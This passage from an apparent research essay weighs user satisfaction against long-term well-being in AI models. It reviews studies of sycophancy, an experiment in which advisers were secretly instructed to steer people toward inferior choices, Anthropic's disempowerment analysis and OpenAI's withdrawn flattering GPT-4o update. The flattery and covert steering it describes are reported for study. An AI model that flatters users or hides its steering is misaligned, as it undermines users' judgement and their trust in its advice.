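The remaining kind of case, in which the assistant is right but the user doesn't welcome its judgement, matters most to anyone who wants assistants to serve reflective preferences. None of these incidents is a clear example. Some of the people who lost GPT-4o may have depended on it in ways they would later regret, and some of those Claude told to go to bed surely needed the sleep. We can't tell from the public record who they were, because people who reject good advice usually describe it as bad advice. The closest example is from tutoring, where pupils grew frustrated with an AI's questions but did at least as well as those taught only by a human.

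A company could separate these causes with an experiment. It could recruit people who have set themselves a bedtime, so that the advice to stop working is right by their own standards. It could then randomly vary whether the assistant says "It's 11:30, your bedtime" or "You've done enough, be kind to yourself", whether it mentions the saved setting behind the reminder, and whether users can switch reminders off. If people who could switch reminders off were content with either wording, the cause would be a lack of control. If a plain, accurate reminder still annoyed them, they would be objecting to the judgement itself.

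### Complaints and cancellations

Angry posts don't show how many users were angry, and they are an even worse guide to how many left. Entrepreneur reports cancellations over ChatGPT's tone but gives no number. The Reddit users who wrote about Claude's bedtime advice were self-selected, as were the people who cast the 631 votes in the Android Authority article's poll on Claude's pushiness.

Suppose a service has 10 million subscribers, and 500 of them post complaints about a new behaviour. If all 500 cancel, the company loses 0.005 per cent of its subscribers. If the behaviour also makes one subscriber in 200 leave without complaining, the company loses another 50,000. A randomised test lasting a few months, like those that platforms run on their feeds, would show whether this was happening.

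A lack of complaints is not a reliable sign that nothing is wrong, either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three inferior ones. One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and the third had the same kind of instruction plus established persuasion techniques.

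The two steering advisers multiplied the odds that a person preferred the inferior option by roughly five to eight. If 10 per cent would have preferred it anyway, steering would raise that to about 36 to 47 per cent. Most people still found these advisers helpful. For financial decisions, 86.8 and 78.9 per cent did, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser. For emotional decisions, concerning a quarrel or low self-esteem, 86.5 and 75.6 per cent did, compared with 87.2 per cent for the neutral adviser. People therefore rated one of the steering advisers helpful almost as often as the neutral one on emotional decisions.

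These advisers worked against the user's interests, unlike a router meant to protect people in distress. But people who can't detect steering towards a bad choice are unlikely to detect well-meant steering either. A company that judged its methods by the number of complaints would have a reason to prefer hidden steering. Claude's bedtime advice drew hundreds of posts because everyone could read it. Deliberately vaguer answers at midnight might have sent the same people to bed without prompting any posts.

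## Whether satisfied users end up better off

If people who get what they ask for usually do well later, assistants have less reason to steer them. Researchers have studied this question using chat records and randomised trials, though most of the trials lasted a few weeks or less.

### Conversations that could undermine a user's judgement

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, analyses 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit her job. Claude might mislead her about her suitability for other roles or lead her to put pay above the creative work she cares about,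 or she might send a cover letter Claude drafted that leaves out her real motives.

The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone valued, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation could have these effects. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". The risk to a user's beliefs would be mild if the assistant failed to correct a mistaken statistic and severe if it confirmed a delusion. The risk to their actions would be mild if they asked "should I send this now?" and severe if they handed over decisions in many areas of life.

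| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5 per cent of those on health and below 1 per cent of those on software development, which came up in about 40 per cent of all conversations. But the researchers don't count losing a skill as disempowerment in itself, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS, so the student who never learns to debug would hardly appear in these figures.

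Claude seldom pushed people into these exchanges. Users asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answer. This is a problem for the view that an assistant should go by the stated request, because the risk came from giving people what they asked for. Still, people often defer to doctors sensibly, and the researchers stress that deference isn't harmful in itself.

### Ratings before and after people acted

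The finding mentioned earlier, that users approved more of potentially disempowering exchanges, comes from more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. When the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened, ratings were below average if users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. Some had sent romantic partners or relatives messages Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

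The drop in ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of a harmful action, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. A man who sent Claude's message to his ex-wife and was glad he did would express no regret. The ratings therefore don't show what share of people who follow Claude's advice come to regret it.

In the main sample, 0.048 per cent of conversations had signs of actual harm to beliefs and 0.018 per cent had signs of harmful actions. The researchers consider these figures a probable lower bound, since people who regret a message may never tell Claude. They looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't trace advice to later consequences such as a divorce. The severity ratings are also approximate. More than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has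 four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement.

Above all, a transcript can't show what would have happened if Claude had replied differently. The man might have sent his ex-wife a worse message without Claude's help. Anthropic says interviews with users, studies across several conversations, and randomised trials would give a fuller picture.

### Advice that people followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a large British trial that tracked people after the conversation. In the trial, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group,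 whose chatbot had also made suggestions. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice.

People who discussed a problem ended up no better off than people who discussed hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires on mood and health into one well-being score. Right after the chat, the people who discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.04. The share of people whose depression or anxiety got markedly worse was also similar in every group, at roughly 6 to 8 per cent.

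People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, by 0.11 points at follow-up. But the gap was larger, at 0.17 points, for advice about hobbies. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better a few weeks later, whatever the suggestions are.

An average can also hide large benefits for a few people. If one person in ten gained 0.4 points and the rest gained nothing, the average would rise by 0.04, which is just within the margin of error. A good decision also doesn't always improve someone's mood within three weeks. A woman who takes the chatbot's advice to retrain as a nurse may be tired and short of money at the follow-up but glad five years later that she did it. Both groups also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

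The trial includes a limited test of whether knowing more about a person helps. Some participants used a chatbot that had received their personal details and their answers to questions about the problem. They followed its advice slightly more often (77.7 per cent against 73.6) and scored 0.05 points higher at follow-up than people whose chatbot lacked this information. However, they did no better than the people who had talked about hobbies. The information also came from the participants themselves, so the result does little to support acting on aims a system has guessed from clicks.

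### Flattery after a quarrel

The study Anderson and colleagues cite in proposing a well-being mode is about *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. It then tested the effects of such endorsement in three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

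In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, those who got endorsement rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault. Endorsement made them feel 1.55 to 2.07 points more in the right and 1.04 to 1.34 points less willing to make amends. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference to these effects.

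People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and after the real quarrels they were 13 per cent more inclined to use the chatbot again. Flattery would thus raise the chatbot's average rating while making users less likely to apologise to a friend.

None of the experiments had a neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The 1.03-point gap could therefore come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. In the real quarrels, nobody heard the other person's side, so some of those who didn't want to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after the chat, not whether anyone later made up with a friend. The "dependence" in the title refers largely to people's trust in the chatbot and their stated willingness to return,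 which is weaker evidence of dependence than a habit they can't break would be.

An assistant can also grant a request without flattering the user. It can correct the spelling in a man's angry email to a colleague without telling him that the colleague deserves it. These experiments are evidence against adding that endorsement, but they don't test an assistant that only fixes the spelling.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

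OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o unintentionally made the model flatter users. The update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, led the model to validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

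OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released it. By Sunday, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

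The episode shows that a model can get good ratings from users and still behave in ways its own developer considers unacceptable. We can't judge from it how users fared, because OpenAI published no figures on what they did after a weekend of such replies. User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem after the release, so the failure lay partly in which feedback the company collected and how it interpreted that feedback. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block a release that failed them, even if users rated the model well.

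Training on approval doesn't always have this result. *Who's in Charge?* used Claude to draft 3,600 conversations in which the next reply could be disempowering, selected the 360 most likely to draw out such replies, and had Claude write 32 answers to each. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then chose among the answers. Its choices were neither much more nor much less disempowering than the average answer. The reward model therefore didn't show the bias found in users' thumbs-up ratings, but it did little to reduce disempowering replies.

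### Several weeks of flattery or friendliness

A single chat about a quarrel may have little effect on someone who talks to friends the next day. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a three-week study, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

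The study was designed mainly to compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social contacts than those with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was small (0.2 standard deviations), and the flattered group spent no less time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seems to explain much of their lower satisfaction. Throughout the study, they also rated their chatbot as more understanding and more helpful than the other group rated theirs.

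Ibrahim and colleagues also found, in a study of 1,099 people, that those who had a single conversation with the flattering chatbot didn't blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral one, and were no less willing to consider that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but this result makes it more plausible that criticism, and not just flattery, produced some of the gap in their experiments.

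People may also be more likely to leave a chatbot that challenges them or ignore its advice, which would limit how much it can help them. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. During the three-week study, people with the challenging chatbot felt less understood, found the conversations less helpful and were less inclined to act on its advice than people with the flattering one.

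First impressions can even be a poor guide to later satisfaction. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the reserved ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. People nonetheless reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

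Even a company that cared only about pleasing its users would do better to ask them again after a month. Outside the laboratory, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used social chatbots more at the start went on using them more, and that this was linked to slightly lower well-being later. The links were very weak (−0.02 to −0.03 on a standardised scale), and they may have arisen because people who were becoming lonelier turned to chatbots more.

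### Evidence that ordinary help does good

Some results favour giving people what they want. The undergraduates who could use any AI tool to study an unfamiliar topic still knew more about it a week later than those who could use none. Luettgau and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which talking to an AI briefly lifted people's mood, although in their own trial any lift had faded by the follow-up. A brief lift may still be enough for someone who wants company for an evening.

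*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial with students at several institutions, found longer-lasting benefits. Over the study, the AI programme helped students feel calmer and protected them against declines in some other positive feelings, but it had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or anger. The programme was built to support well-being, so the trial is better evidence for a service with that goal than for an assistant that does whatever users ask.

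Practical help may do the most good in cases that a general well-being score would barely register. If a chatbot tells the tenant to answer the court by Thursday and he keeps his home, he has gained a great deal, even if he feels no happier three weeks later than he did before the letter came. To detect such gains, researchers would have to count evictions, missed deadlines and lost benefits among people who were at risk of them. *Who's in Charge?* also puts safety first for people in acute crisis, and warns that trying to strengthen someone's independence could do harm if it delays help.

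### The missing comparison

Even if flattery harms people, an assistant that acts on its guesses about their goals might harm them more. If it guessed well, it could leave them better off than a neutral assistant would, but if it guessed badly and annoyed them, it could leave them worse off than a flattering one would. The experiments on flattery compare only flattering and neutral assistants, so they don't show how people would fare with an assistant that acts on such guesses.

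A direct test would recruit people who already use an assistant for study, work and personal decisions, and ask them to write down their goals for the next six months. The researchers would then assign them at random to one of four versions of the same model:

- one that does what they ask
- one that warns them once and then does what they ask
- one that coaches them towards the goals they wrote down
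- one that coaches them towards goals it has inferred, without seeing the list

All four versions would avoid flattery and respond to emergencies in the same way, so that the results reflected differences in steering. The two coaching versions would also have to justify their advice equally well. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI when it justified the advice badly. Participants would rate their conversations at the time, then report regrets and progress after one, three and six months. Where possible, the researchers would check those reports against records such as exam marks. They could then see whether the people who gave the highest ratings in the first week were doing better in the sixth month.

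The trial would need to be large. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups requires about 16/*d*² people in each group. A difference of 0.2, like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found in social satisfaction, requires about 400 per group. But if only one person in five makes a request that conflicts with a long-term goal, a difference of 0.2 among those people shrinks to 0.04 across the whole group, and each group needs about 10,000. The trial could be smaller if it recruited people who expect such conflicts, such as students with weekly deadlines or people trying to stop gambling.

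The researchers would also have to track people who leave. If coaching raises outcomes by 0.3 for those who stay but 40 per cent quit early and gain nothing, the average benefit is 0.18. A company that surveyed only its remaining users would report 0.3. Random assignment would also give coaches to some people who don't want one, which tests coaching as a default rather than as an opt-in mode. To test the mode that Anderson and colleagues propose, the researchers could recruit only people who want coaching and make a random half wait six months for it.

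The study by Ibrahim and colleagues comes close in some respects, with random assignment, a challenging chatbot, a group without AI and repeated conversations. But it lasted only three weeks, and its challenging chatbot questioned people's views in general instead of holding them to goals they had chosen. The 12-week chess trial, in which only some students could ask for solutions, measured a longer-term result, but everyone in it had joined a club to get better at chess. It is harder to assume a goal for people who use an assistant for everything, and a trial of such an assistant would have to run long enough for some of them to change their minds about what they wanted.
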